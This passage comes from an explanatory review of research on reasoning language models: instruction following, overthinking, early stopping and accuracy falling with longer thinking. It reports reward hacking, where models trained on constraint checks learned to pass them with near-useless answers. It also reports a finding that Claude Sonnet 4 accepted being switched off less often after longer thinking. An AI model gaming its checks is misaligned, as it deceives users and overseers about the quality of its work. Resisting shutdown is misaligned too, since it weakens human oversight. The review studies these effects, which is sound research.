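These gains are relative to thinking every time, and never thinking was usually better still. On IFEval, ten of the 13 models listed scored higher with the plain instruction than with the classifier, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct at 75.2%. The classifier scores come from the other half of the prompts, so small differences may not mean much. Self-reflection sometimes beat the plain instruction. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 63.6% when it answered directly, 57.7% when it thought first and 74.3% when it checked its own draft.

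### Distance and attention

Both groups suggest that thinking pulls a model's attention away from the constraints. As a language model writes each token, it gives every earlier token a weight that determines how much that token influences the next one. These attention weights add up to 1. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to find the words in each prompt that state a constraint, and then calculated

constraint attention = average attention weight on those words

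They averaged this over the tokens of the final answer and subtracted the value with thinking from the value without it. The difference was positive in most cases, so the answer drew less on the constraints after thinking. The difference was larger when thinking caused a violation than when it helped, especially in the early and middle layers. They show these results for two models, with about 1 billion and 1.5 billion parameters.

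Some of the drop in attention is unavoidable. If a model spread its attention evenly over 200 tokens, each would get 0.5%. After 800 more tokens of thinking, each would get 0.1%, and the constraints would lose no more attention than the other original tokens. The model can also attend to a copy of the constraint if the trace restates it. The contrast between harmful and helpful thinking is better evidence, but it is a correlation, and Li and colleagues didn't change the attention to see whether the violations went away.

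If distance from the instruction were the main cause, longer traces should do more harm. Li and colleagues correlated the length of each trace with the change in score that thinking produced on the same prompt. The correlations ranged from −0.18 to 0.15 across models and benchmarks, with no consistent direction. This is a fairer comparison than grouping responses by length, because it measures each response against a direct answer to the same prompt. But chat models prompted to think probably write much shorter traces than reasoning models do, so distance could still matter over thousands of tokens.

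Newer results also count against the idea that thinking generally harms instruction following. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B with thinking off and on, using three benchmarks, including ComplexBench, that together give nine scores. Both models did better on all nine when thinking was on. On AdvancedIF, Qwen3-4B satisfied every criterion for 30.9% of the prompts without thinking and 41.1% with it. These models learned to think during training, which may be why thinking helped them but hurt Li and colleagues' chat models.

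A simpler explanation for poor instruction following after reasoning training is that the reward never checked it, so nothing in the training protected that skill. This would explain why the results of reinforcement learning alone vary so much in direction. It also fits Wei and colleagues' results on MathIF, where only the version trained on constraints got better at following them. (Training on constraints can also make a model reason less before it answers, so their result doesn't rule out an effect of distance.)

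The distance between the instructions and the answer might explain why the same model follows fewer constraints when it thinks longer, while the lack of a reward for following instructions concerns how training changes the model. On present evidence, the missing reward matters more. The case for distance depends heavily on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that researchers forced to keep thinking, and on repeated constraints that may have worked only as reminders.

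### Rewarding constraints directly

If the reward is the problem, a developer can add constraint following to it. This easily raises scores but creates other problems. Yoon and colleagues trained three models on about 95,000 prompts: Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with thinking off and on, and an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model. The reward was the share of constraints the response satisfied, as checked by a program. They then tested the models on IFBench, which adds unfamiliar constraints to real user requests, and had GPT-5.6 Sol rate from 1 to 10 how well each response answered the request.

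| Average of five set-ups | Constraints satisfied | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.0% | 4.51 |
| Reward for constraints only | 44.9% | 2.96 |
| Reward for constraints, with CALIF | 34.6% | 4.59 |

With the ordinary reward, the models learned to pass the checker with answers of little use. This is reward hacking, or earning the reward without doing what the designers wanted. With thinking turned off, Qwen3-1.7B's average response shrank from 485 tokens to 152.

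CALIF is Yoon and colleagues' remedy. They start from the observation that a good response y to a request x with constraints c should make both of these terms large:

log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x)

The first term is high when the response meets the constraints, and the second is high when the response is a likely answer to the request alone. The usual reward covers only the first. Rewarding the second directly also failed, because the model learned to produce repetitive text, which is very predictable. Its responses grew to 1,677 tokens and their quality fell to 1.91.

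CALIF therefore uses the second term only within limits. The starting model writes one answer with the constraints and one without, and their likelihoods set a lower and an upper bound. A response between the bounds earns a bonus of 0.1 if it meets at least one constraint. A response below the lower bound gets the ordinary reward, and one above the upper bound gets nothing. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model worked less well. When it was strong enough to preserve Qwen3-1.7B's answer quality, the share of constraints satisfied rose by less than a point, compared with 6.6 points under CALIF.

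Other groups have changed the constraints or the checker. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) have models draft a document from an outline, with constraints that apply only to certain sections. They report that training on these tasks leads to much less reward hacking than training on IFTrain, a common set of constraints. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) replaces the checking program with a language model that works through a checklist, which gives partial credit and can cover requirements that no program can check. The method improved instruction following substantially, but the results depended on the quality of both the checklist and the model using it. In *Beyond the Trade-off* (2025), which trains reasoning models to follow instructions, performance dropped when the researchers removed the rule-based checks and relied on a learned reward alone.

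Training on constraints can in turn harm maths performance. Wei and colleagues gave their models 32 attempts at each problem in a fixed maths set. After training on constraints, the share of problems that Qwen3-8B-Base never solved rose from 20.3% to 64.1%. The model had started giving an answer first instead of working through the problem, and forcing it to begin with a worked step recovered some of the loss.

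Doing both kinds of training in sequence didn't solve this. After constraint training, 20 steps of maths training reduced the share of problems the model never solved from 65.6% to 50.8%, but left only 1.6% of the problems with a mix of right and wrong answers, so the model had almost nothing more to learn from. In the opposite order, constraint training undid much of the earlier progress in maths unless a strong penalty limited how much the model changed, and that penalty also gave the smallest gains on constraints. Wei and colleagues ran each configuration only once and didn't report a run that mixed the two kinds of problem throughout.

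Current frontier models can also meet constraints at the expense of answer quality. Yoon and colleagues gave several of them IFBench requests with and without the added constraints, and averaged quality ratings from three judge models. All the models answered well without constraints. Adding constraints lowered quality, most of all in the models that satisfied the most constraints. For one request, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote an explanation that scored 9.33. When the request also called for exactly five numbers, its whole reply was "No. 0 1 2 3 4,", which passed the check but scored 2.00 for quality.

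The Olmo 3 family makes it easier to tell which training stage is responsible, because its developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. That stage included constraints alongside other tasks. In all three pairs Yoon and colleagues tested, the later version satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers.

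## Overthinking on short and easy tasks

Reasoning models often keep thinking after they have found the answer. This overthinking wastes tokens if the answer stays the same, and it is harmful if the model abandons a right answer for a wrong one. Researchers have found a great deal of waste on easy questions. Harm is harder to establish, and most of the evidence for it comes from difficult questions.

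### Measuring the waste

*Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) made overthinking well known. On the question in its title, reasoning models used about 20 times as many tokens as ordinary models. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from the Qwen team, had the right answer after 39 tokens but used 901 in total, writing 13 solutions, some of them in binary and Roman numerals.

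Chen and colleagues also tested QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 on maths problems from primary school to competition level. In more than 92% of the responses that contained the right answer, the first solution was already right. In the rest, rechecking corrected an earlier error.

Both models wrote more tokens on harder problems but more separate solutions on easier ones. R1 averaged 4.6 solutions on the two easiest levels of MATH-500 and 3.9 on the two hardest. The models therefore adjust their effort to some extent, but they also repeat their checks on problems that need little checking. That looks like a habit carried over from hard problems, as the heuristics reading would predict. But a general reasoner might do the same if its training had never penalized token use.

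Pu, Saxon and colleagues (2025), in *THOUGHTTERMINATOR*, measure the waste as excess length. For each question they calculate

excess length = mean length of the model's responses − length of the shortest correct response from any tested model

and then average over the questions. Suppose a model gives three correct responses of 40, 300 and 900 tokens, and no other model gives a shorter correct one. The mean is 413 tokens, so the excess is 373. If another model answers correctly in 10 tokens, the first model's excess rises to 403, although its own behaviour hasn't changed. The shortest correct response may also be a lucky guess, particularly on a multiple-choice question, so the measure can overstate the waste on hard problems.

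Pu and colleagues first measured excess tokens on competition maths, graduate-level science and logic puzzles. Five reasoning models averaged 3,698 to 11,248 excess tokens, compared with 90 to 1,755 for eight ordinary models. These tests contained few easy questions, so the researchers wrote DUMB500, 500 questions that people can answer without effort. It covers basic arithmetic, casual conversation, simple programs, and short tasks such as paraphrasing.

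Models that wrote more did not score higher on the arithmetic, and they scored lower on the other three parts. But the models differ in much more than length. GPT-4o also graded the conversations and short tasks partly on conciseness, so an answer could lose marks just for being long. The result for the programs is more informative because they had to pass test cases.

### Thinking on and off

Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner comparison in *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, testing Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 235 billion parameters with thinking on and off. They report that on simple reasoning tasks, thinking mainly helped models below 4 to 8 billion parameters, and gains in larger models mostly approached zero.

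Their own results for the largest model don't fit that threshold. ASDiv is a set of school maths problems sorted by grade. The date questions ask, for example, what the date will be 1,000 days from now.

| Qwen3-235B | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, thinking on | Average words, off | Average words, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDiv, grade 1 | 97.4% | 100.0% | 47 | 320 |
| ASDiv, grade 5 | 76.0% | 90.4% | 127 | 702 |
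| GSM8K | 74.8% | 91.5% | 118 | 1,022 |
| Dates, easiest level | 95.9% | 99.4% | 71 | 261 |
| Dates, middle level | 32.2% | 52.5% | 309 | 2,486 |
| Dates, hardest level | 8.7% | 45.4% | 324 | 3,336 |

Thinking added little where the model was already nearly perfect, and 14 to 37 points elsewhere. The model's failure rate without thinking therefore seems a better guide than its size to how much thinking helps. But some of the gain on GSM8K may reflect a low score with thinking off. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, scored 92.6% on GSM8K with responses of about 220 tokens.

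Zhang and colleagues also found that thinking made almost no difference on three "knowledge recall" tasks. Only one of these tests memory. The other two supply a text and ask the model to find a fact in it or notice that the answer is missing. The result is therefore compatible with the 4 to 7 point gains that Wang and colleagues measured on TriviaQA.

### Right answers that later steps overturn

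In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) tested whether models find the right answer partway through a trace and then lose it, which comparing accuracy with thinking on and off can't show. They split each finished trace into steps at its line breaks and, after every step, inserted a sentence that forced the model to answer immediately. The shortest sufficient trace ends at the first step where the forced answer is right.

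Suppose the right answer is 12. The model answers 7 before thinking, 12 after its first and second steps, and 9 after its third and last step. The shortest sufficient trace is one step long, and the overthinking is harmful because it changes a correct answer to a wrong one. If the model had ended on 12, the last two steps would only have been wasteful.

Caldarella and colleagues mostly tested models that take both images and text. With full traces, these models averaged 66.5% accuracy, and on another 10.1% of questions they reached the right answer but ended on a wrong one. One model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared, then changed its answer to herring, although by its own explanation herring would increase.

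The models lost right answers less often on tests where they did well. On AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, they got at least 80% right and lost a right answer on 4% to 8%. The text-only tests were much harder, and Qwen3 lost a right answer on 22.1% of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on 33.3% of AIME 2025.

Some of these "lost" answers were probably just lucky guesses. With four options, five independent random guesses have a 76% chance of including the right one, and Qwen3's traces on GPQA averaged about 126 steps. Forced answers at neighbouring steps aren't independent, so the real effect is smaller than this suggests. Luck should matter much less on AIME, where the answer can be any whole number up to 999.

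When a model had the right answer at some point, it still ended on a wrong one for 11% of multiple-choice questions and 24% of free-form questions. Caldarella and colleagues argue that random guessing would produce the opposite pattern, because a guess is more likely to be right when there are few options. The argument is reasonable, but the two formats used different questions, so difficulty may also have contributed.

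They also report that stopping Qwen3's thinking at the right moment would raise its GPQA score from 55.8% to 77.9%. This 22.1-point gain is the same quantity as the harmful rate, and finding the right moment requires the answer key. Qwen3 scored 37.0% without any thinking, so its thinking still did much more good than harm.

In a more practical test, the researchers stopped each trace once the forced answer had stayed the same for a set number of steps. Waiting for five unchanged steps roughly halved the average length and lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%. Waiting for two steps cut the length by 70% and lowered accuracy to 63.2%. They report that the harmful rate rose from 10.1% to 18.4% with the five-step rule and 14.1% with the two-step rule, and conclude that shorter traces don't prevent harm.

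Those harmful rates are inconsistent. Accuracy plus the harmful rate is the share of questions that the model answered correctly at some point, which was 76.6% for the full traces. Cutting the same traces short can't increase that share, yet it is 82.7% with the five-step rule. The fall in accuracy is better evidence that this kind of early stopping doesn't help.

### First guesses

Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) propose in *The First Impression Problem* that a model forms a quick guess when it reads a question and keeps rechecking if its reasoning disagrees with that guess. When asked how many times "r" occurs in "strawberry", DeepSeek-R1 tended to guess two, counted three, and then kept rechecking the count.

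To measure the guess, they had each model answer 64 times without thinking and compared these answers with its final answer after thinking. Traces were 21% to 43% longer on the half of the questions where the two disagreed more. In the more detailed breakdown, the models took about as long to reach a first answer whether the disagreement was large or small, and the extra length came after that answer. This suggests that the traces weren't longer simply because the questions were harder.

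Dang and colleagues then ran two interventions on R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. In one, they deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the model had produced an answer in its trace. This reduced the number of tokens the model wrote after its first answer by 54% on AIME 2024, from 5,773 to 2,683, and by 31% to 36% on four other test sets. Accuracy changed by less than a point on letter counting and rose on the harder sets, by one problem out of 30 on AIME 2024 and three on AIME 2025.

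This shows that much of the later thinking was unnecessary, but not that the first guess caused that thinking. Deleting the question also removes what the model would need to check its work properly.

The other intervention changed the first guess itself. The researchers fine-tuned the model on right or wrong letter counts for particular words, then asked it about those words. Compared with training on statements about other words, false statements lengthened the average response from 356 to 455 tokens and lowered accuracy from 89.5% to 83.4%. True statements shortened it from 601 to 412 tokens and raised accuracy from 67.0% to 76.6%. The results for false statements are better evidence, because a model that has just learned the right answer would finish sooner anyway. They show that a wrong first guess can cause both extra thinking and errors, at least in one distilled model counting letters.

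### Missing premises

Models also think for a long time about questions that can't be answered. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, asked DeepSeek-R1 "What is the value of a?" with no other information. The model wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2.

A larger test used 582 GSM8K problems, each with a necessary number removed. A model passed if it pointed out the gap and either declined to answer or asked for the missing information.

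| Model | Tokens, complete problem | Tokens, number missing | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |

All four reasoning models in the table wrote at least twice as much when the number was missing, while the two ordinary models wrote slightly less. Three of the reasoning models also passed much less often. The exception, o1, passed more often than any other model in the study, so reinforcement learning on reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model worse at spotting these gaps.

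About 95% of R1's traces questioned whether the problem was solvable, on average by the second step, but R1 declined to answer or asked for information in only 16.5% of cases. *AbstentionBench* reports a similar gap between traces and final answers. The 95% figure is weaker evidence that R1 detected the missing information if its traces also often question whether complete problems are solvable.

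### Long chains of easy steps

A simple task can also be long. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) gave models chains of rules such as "if A, then B; if B, then C", with random strings in place of the letters. They told the model that the first item was true and asked whether the last one was. They tested each model on 20 chains at each length, up to 128 steps.

At 128 steps, all five small instruction-tuned models answered every question correctly. Among the small reasoning models, R1-Distill-Llama-8B got 70% right, and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Gemma 4 E2B each made one mistake. Only R1-Distill-Llama-8B clearly failed, and with 20 questions, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 48% to 86%.

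This is weak evidence of overthinking, because the correct answer was always "True". A model that ignored the rules and always answered "True" would score 100%. Another part of the benchmark suggests the instruction-tuned models may have done something similar. Islam and colleagues added a statement that contradicted the chain and counted only "Indeterminate" as correct. All five small instruction-tuned models scored zero, usually by answering "True", while the reasoning models scored between 7.5% and 72.5%.

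This seems to conflict with Fan and colleagues' results, in which most reasoning models were worse at noticing a faulty question. The set-up may explain the difference, since Islam and colleagues listed "Indeterminate" among the possible answers, whereas Fan and colleagues' models had to object unprompted. Islam and colleagues also never told the models to choose "Indeterminate" when the premises conflicted, so some failures may reflect a different reading of the options.

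### Putting a price on length

Fan and colleagues suspect that models overthink because the usual reward doesn't penalize length. A right answer earns 1 whether it takes 50 tokens or 5,000, so the reward favors any checking that improves accuracy even slightly, however long it takes. They didn't test this directly, but they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on only 50 of R1's responses to unanswerable formulas, after which it wrote longer responses and abstained less. This shows that distillation can spread overthinking, but it doesn't explain how R1 came to overthink.

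The obvious remedy is to subtract a small penalty from the reward for each token in the response. Under the usual reward, the three correct responses of 40, 300 and 900 tokens all score 1, so GRPO learns nothing from them. With a length penalty, their advantages are about +1.04, +0.31 and −1.35. On questions the model always gets right, even a very small penalty has its full effect, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards and the size of the penalty cancels out.

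If all three responses were wrong, the shortest would again get +1.04, and the model would learn to give up quickly on problems it couldn't yet solve. A developer can avoid this by penalizing length only in correct answers. *Don't Overthink It* (Yue, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to shorten reasoning, describes a related method called S-GRPO, which stops the model at several points in one trace and gives correct answers a larger reward the earlier they come.

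Strict limits can lower accuracy, as the drop in maths scores under Fu and colleagues' 1,000-token limit showed. Training on short solutions can have a similar effect. Chen and colleagues trained QwQ-32B-Preview on its own responses with redundant solutions removed, and report 48.6% fewer tokens on MATH-500 with no loss of accuracy. When Dang and colleagues applied the method to R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, it halved response length on letter counting and raised accuracy from 73.4% to 78.9%. On AIME 2024, it shortened responses by 22% but lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 50.0%.

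### Choosing when to think

Another approach is to train the model to decide whether a question needs thinking. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) tested ordinary models, and reasoning models with thinking off, on easy and hard questions. The models scored 81% to 97% on the easy set and 3.5% to 32% on the hard set. Skipping the thinking is therefore fairly safe on easy questions, but a model that misclassifies a hard question as easy will usually get it wrong.

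Caldarella and colleagues tested DualMind-VLM, a model with this training. Its traces were about half as long as those of VL-Rethinker, a model trained to think more, with almost the same accuracy (66.3% and 66.6%). It also abandoned a right answer less often, on 8.6% of questions compared with 11.1%. The two models differ in other ways, so the training may not explain the whole difference.

### Stopping early

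Early stopping ends the reasoning trace early without changing the model's weights. Some methods in Yue and colleagues' survey ask the model for a provisional answer and stop if its confidence is high enough. Others use a probe to predict whether the current answer is right, or block words such as "wait" that tend to start another round of checking.

Pu and colleagues' method, ThoughtTerminator, sets a token limit based on the question's estimated difficulty, regularly reminds the model how many tokens remain, and forces an answer when they run out. Zhang and colleagues instead stopped a model once it had confirmed the same answer a set number of times in a row. They tested this rule on the middle level of the date questions.

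| Method | Model | Reduction in length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | QwQ-32B | 91% of the excess | 94% → 80% |
| Deadline | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 80% of the excess | 92% → 80% |
| Deadline | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 79% of the excess | 50% → 80% |
| Stop after two confirmations | Qwen3-32B | 53% | 84% → 69% |
| Stop after three confirmations | Qwen3-32B | 38% | 84% → 80% |
| Stop after two confirmations | Qwen3-235B | 52% | 53% → 62% |

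Early stopping helped the models that did badly with full traces and hurt those that did well. A weak model may gain because it would otherwise loop or abandon a right answer, while a strong one loses checks that caught mistakes. The deadline results are odd because all five models that Pu and colleagues tested ended between 79% and 81%, despite ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

The right stopping point also depends on the model. Two confirmations were enough for Qwen3-235B, but stopping after two lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 15 points. Zhang and colleagues adjusted the rule for each model on the same questions they used to test it, so the rule might work less well on new questions.

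## When accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer

Reasoning models usually do better on hard problems when they think for longer. Inverse scaling in test-time compute is the opposite pattern, in which accuracy falls as the thinking trace gets longer. The best-known evidence comes from *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* by Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025). They designed tasks to produce the pattern and tested nine reasoning models on them: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, OpenAI's o3-mini, o4-mini and o3, and the open models Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

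All nine had already gone through reasoning training, so the results concern the effect of longer thinking, not of the training.

### Three ways to vary the length

In the "controlled" set-up, Gema and colleagues specified a thinking budget in the prompt, such as 1,024 or 4,096 tokens, and told the model to use all of it. They also included a keyword, ranging from "think" to "ultrathink". A budget of zero meant that thinking was off. OpenAI's models don't allow that, so the researchers used their low, medium and high effort settings instead. Models wrote more when given a larger budget, though not in proportion. The researchers averaged accuracy over all responses with the same requested budget.

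In the "natural" set-up, the prompt asked for step-by-step thinking and didn't mention length. The researchers sampled five responses to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and compared accuracy across the ranks. Each rank has one response to every question, so hard questions can't make the long responses look less accurate, as they could when Fu and colleagues grouped MathIF responses by length.

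The "cautioned" set-up named a budget of 1,024 to 16,384 tokens but told the model that it didn't need to use it all.

The controlled and cautioned prompts change how long a model thinks, so any change in accuracy is an effect of the prompt. In the natural set-up, however, response length varies without intervention, so something else may make a response both long and wrong.

### Counting with distractors

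In a typical counting question, you have an apple and an orange, and a friend tells you in a riddle that there is a 61% probability that they are a Red Delicious apple and a navel orange. The question is how many fruits you have. The answer is 2, as it is for all 2,500 counting questions. Gema and colleagues varied the number of distractors (irrelevant statements such as the riddle) from one to five.

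With little or no thinking, the models were nearly perfect. When prompted to think longer, Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% accuracy to between 85% and 90%. DeepSeek-R1 had the largest drop. In the natural set-up with five distractors, its accuracy was 70% in its shortest responses and 30% in its longest. The researchers ran a compressed copy of R1, with weights stored at 4-bit precision, which may have made it less reliable. OpenAI's o3 stayed close to perfect, perhaps partly because it wrote shorter traces.

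In the traces that ended in a wrong answer, a model typically worked on the irrelevant details, considered the simple answer, and then went back to the details. The models also tried to use every piece of information in the prompt. This habit makes sense in competition maths, where most of the numbers in a problem matter. Reasoning training may strengthen it, but Gema and colleagues didn't test where it came from.

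A second version replaced the probability statements with snippets of Python code. Opus 4's accuracy fell to about 80% with longer thinking. OpenAI's models improved but still scored lower than Opus 4 did after its decline, so a model whose accuracy falls with longer thinking isn't necessarily worse overall than one whose accuracy rises.

The high scores without thinking are easy to over-interpret, because a model that skipped the middle of the prompt and always answered "2" would score 100%. The effect also depends on the kind of distractor. The harmful distractors looked like maths or programming problems to solve. When Gema and colleagues instead used statements about AI alignment, cognitive biases or philosophy, accuracy dropped by about 2 points at most, even though one of these statements claimed that 90% of models agree with the user that there are four items.

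### Familiar paradoxes

Gema and colleagues suspected that the models were reacting to how a question looked. To test this, they disguised 812 trivial questions as famous puzzles. The birthday paradox, for example, is the surprising fact that in a group of only 23 people, two probably share a birthday. Their version describes a room of n people with a 50.7% chance of a shared birthday, and then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is 1. (Google DeepMind once put a question like this on a recruitment page to catch applicants who were using language models.)

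Opus 4 and R1 became less accurate with longer thinking in both the controlled and the natural set-ups. They often began their reasoning by naming the paradox, then applied its standard solution to a question that didn't need it.

In the controlled set-up, o3 did better when the researchers added more distractors, even though this had generally made the plain counting questions harder for other models. The researchers think the extra text hid the resemblance to the famous puzzle, so o3 was more likely to answer the question it was asked.

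The heuristics reading predicts this kind of error, in which a problem that looks familiar triggers a practised method. But the error isn't specific to reinforcement learning. Explanations of the birthday paradox are common online, so a model could have learned to associate the familiar wording with the method before any reasoning training.

### Predicting grades

In the next task, Gema and colleagues tested models on real data about 500 students from a public dataset. The models predicted each student's grade, from 0 to 10, using facts such as hours of study, hours of sleep and stress level. The researchers measured the root mean square error, which is roughly the typical gap between the predicted and actual grades.

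Study time was by far the best predictor of the actual grades, with a correlation of 0.73. When Opus 4 answered without thinking, its predictions mostly followed study time. As its thinking budget grew, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, and its errors got larger. This may be because it is easy to argue that a tired, stressed student would do badly, and longer thinking gives a model more room to make that argument.

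Among the other models, Qwen3-32B became more accurate with longer thinking, while o3 and o4-mini changed little. R1's errors grew, but Gema and colleagues mention that it sometimes gave a student's ID number instead of a grade, and a few errors that large could account for much of its decline. In the natural set-up, only Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini clearly did worse in their longer responses.

Worked examples largely removed the problem. When the prompt included 8 or 16 other students with their grades, every model became more accurate, and for all except o3-mini the error no longer grew with longer reasoning. In the traces, models look for the most similar students and base the prediction on those students' grades. Without examples, a model has no information about how grades work in this dataset, so further reasoning can only elaborate on its general assumptions.

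### Logic-grid puzzles

A logic-grid puzzle gives clues about several people, such as their jobs and positions in a row, and asks a question such as "Where is the designer standing?" The solver must combine the clues until only one arrangement fits. Gema and colleagues used 200 of these puzzles, with grids from 5×5 to 8×8. They estimate that a model that made no mistakes could fill in the largest grid in about 6,400 tokens, well within the 16,000 it had for thinking.

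When prompted to think for longer, all three Claude models and o3-mini solved more puzzles, although the two newer Claude models dipped in the middle of the range. The other five models showed no clear trend. For R1, however, the paper describes a pronounced decline in the main text but a flat or noisy trend in the appendix. In the natural set-up, all nine models were less accurate in their longer responses.

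Some of the Claude models' improvement may come simply from switching thinking on, because the controlled results include a thinking budget of zero. That can't explain o3-mini's gain, because o3-mini always thinks. But its accuracy fell with more effort in the cautioned set-up, so the wording of the prompt seems to matter too.

Gema and colleagues also gave the models 15 multiple-choice tests of attitudes relevant to AI safety. On one test, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47% with longer thinking. However, these are stated preferences, o3 moved slightly in the opposite direction, and most of the other tests showed flat or noisy trends.

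### Where longer thinking did no harm

Gema and colleagues report many results without inverse scaling. They tested Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on four standard sets of school arithmetic, and accuracy hardly changed with the thinking budget. One set, GSM-IC, adds irrelevant details to GSM8K problems, much like the counting task, but its distractors are simple facts, whereas those in the counting task look harder than the question itself. The models also wrote fewer than 1,000 tokens on these problems, so the results are little evidence of what much longer thinking would do.

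They also tested nine tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. Longer thinking mostly helped or made no difference, so tasks that get harder for larger models evidently don't always get harder with more thinking. On one task, which asks for an exact copy of an ungrammatical sentence, all three models improved. The main exception was a task that requires an unexpected ending to a well-known phrase. Sonnet 4 did worse on it with thinking than without, but longer thinking didn't lower its accuracy further.

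Results were mixed even on the tasks designed to produce inverse scaling. The table counts how many of the nine models got clearly worse or better, based on the descriptions in the paper's appendix. The other models had flat or noisy trends. A change counted as clear if it exceeded 2 points of accuracy, or 0.05 in the error on grades, and the confidence intervals didn't overlap.

| Task | Asked to think longer: worse | Asked to think longer: better | Longer natural responses: worse | Longer natural responses: better |
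|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, maths distractors | 3 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Counting, code distractors | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Grades, no examples | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Grades, with examples | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Logic-grid puzzles | 0 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total, out of 45 | 13 | 11 | 21 | 0 |

The main text describes a few of these trends differently, for example calling Sonnet 4's results on grades noisy, but small corrections wouldn't change the overall contrast. When the prompt asked for longer thinking, models improved almost as often as they got worse. When response length varied naturally, a model's longer responses were never clearly better than its shorter ones.

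### Cause or symptom

We would expect that contrast if a long trace is often a symptom of trouble. Suppose a model tries the same puzzle five times. In three attempts it starts with a sound deduction and gets the right answer after about 2,000 tokens. In the other two it makes an early mistake, runs into contradictions, and gives a wrong answer after 8,000 tokens. Accuracy falls from 100% in the short attempts to 0% in the long ones, but the extra 6,000 tokens didn't cause the failures. Both long attempts had already gone wrong, so stopping them at 2,000 tokens wouldn't have produced the right answer.

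A reader of the LessWrong version of *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* made this objection, suggesting that confusion might cause both the length and the errors. The objection applies to the natural set-up, where R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% and all nine models declined on the logic puzzles. The reader directed it at the set-up with requested budgets, because some responses within each budget run longer than others, but it doesn't apply there because Gema and colleagues averaged over all the responses with the same requested budget.

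The researchers' reading of the puzzle traces also suggests this. The shortest responses worked through the clues in order, while the longest tested one hypothesis after another and repeatedly questioned earlier deductions. The approach a model takes could easily determine both how much it writes and whether its answer is correct.

Other groups have found the same relationship on ordinary problems. *Re²* (2026), which trains models to restart a problem, sampled 128 responses to each problem and found that longer ones were less accurate. *Re²* concluded from examples of these responses that the extra length typically followed an early critical mistake, such as choosing the wrong solution path, after which more tokens seldom helped.

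Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, looked for a better predictor than length. They collected 16 traces per question from ten reasoning models on 300 competition maths problems and 198 graduate-level science questions. To remove the effect of difficulty, they compared each trace only with the average for the same question. Shorter traces were more accurate for most models, especially on hard maths problems. They then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet map each trace as a graph of steps and calculated

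failed-step fraction = steps in abandoned attempts / all steps

If a trace has 20 steps and the model spends 8 of them on an approach it later abandons, the fraction of abandoned steps is 0.4. A low fraction predicted a correct answer in all ten models, and did so more consistently than a short trace. This suggests that length matters mainly as a sign of how many failed attempts a trace contains.

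Feng and colleagues describe two further experiments as evidence of causation. In the first, they sampled 64 responses per problem and chose the one with the lowest failed-step fraction, which raised accuracy by up to 10% on AIME 2025. This shows only that the fraction is a good predictor, since it could help identify wrong answers even if it were just a symptom of failure. In the second, more convincing experiment, they deleted the abandoned attempts from traces that had led to wrong answers, and accuracy improved substantially. The models had apparently kept using material from those attempts. A failed attempt can therefore reduce accuracy by remaining in the trace, even if an earlier mistake made the trace long.

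*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on questions about what characters in a story believe, and found that errors clustered among extremely long responses, especially on the most complex of three benchmarks. The paper argues that complexity causes slow thinking to collapse. But like Fu and colleagues' grouping of MathIF responses, this comparison doesn't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

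*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) did separate responses by question. Length was most strongly related to accuracy on questions that a model got right only some of the time. On those questions, accuracy peaked at or just below the average length of the correct responses and was lower for shorter and longer ones. Accuracy stayed high at nearly every length on easy questions and low on the hardest. Some of this pattern is unavoidable, because length can't predict success on a question that a model always gets right or always gets wrong. But the result for easy questions makes the counting task look unusual, because models find it easy at first and then get it wrong as their reasoning gets longer.

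Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, compared requested and natural length on the GPQA science questions. The team shares several members with the earlier study and used models of the same generation. Larger requested budgets raised accuracy. When the researchers instead split the responses to each question at the median length, the longer half was about as accurate as the shorter half, but its errors were less consistent. They measured this by dividing a model's error into two parts:

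error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

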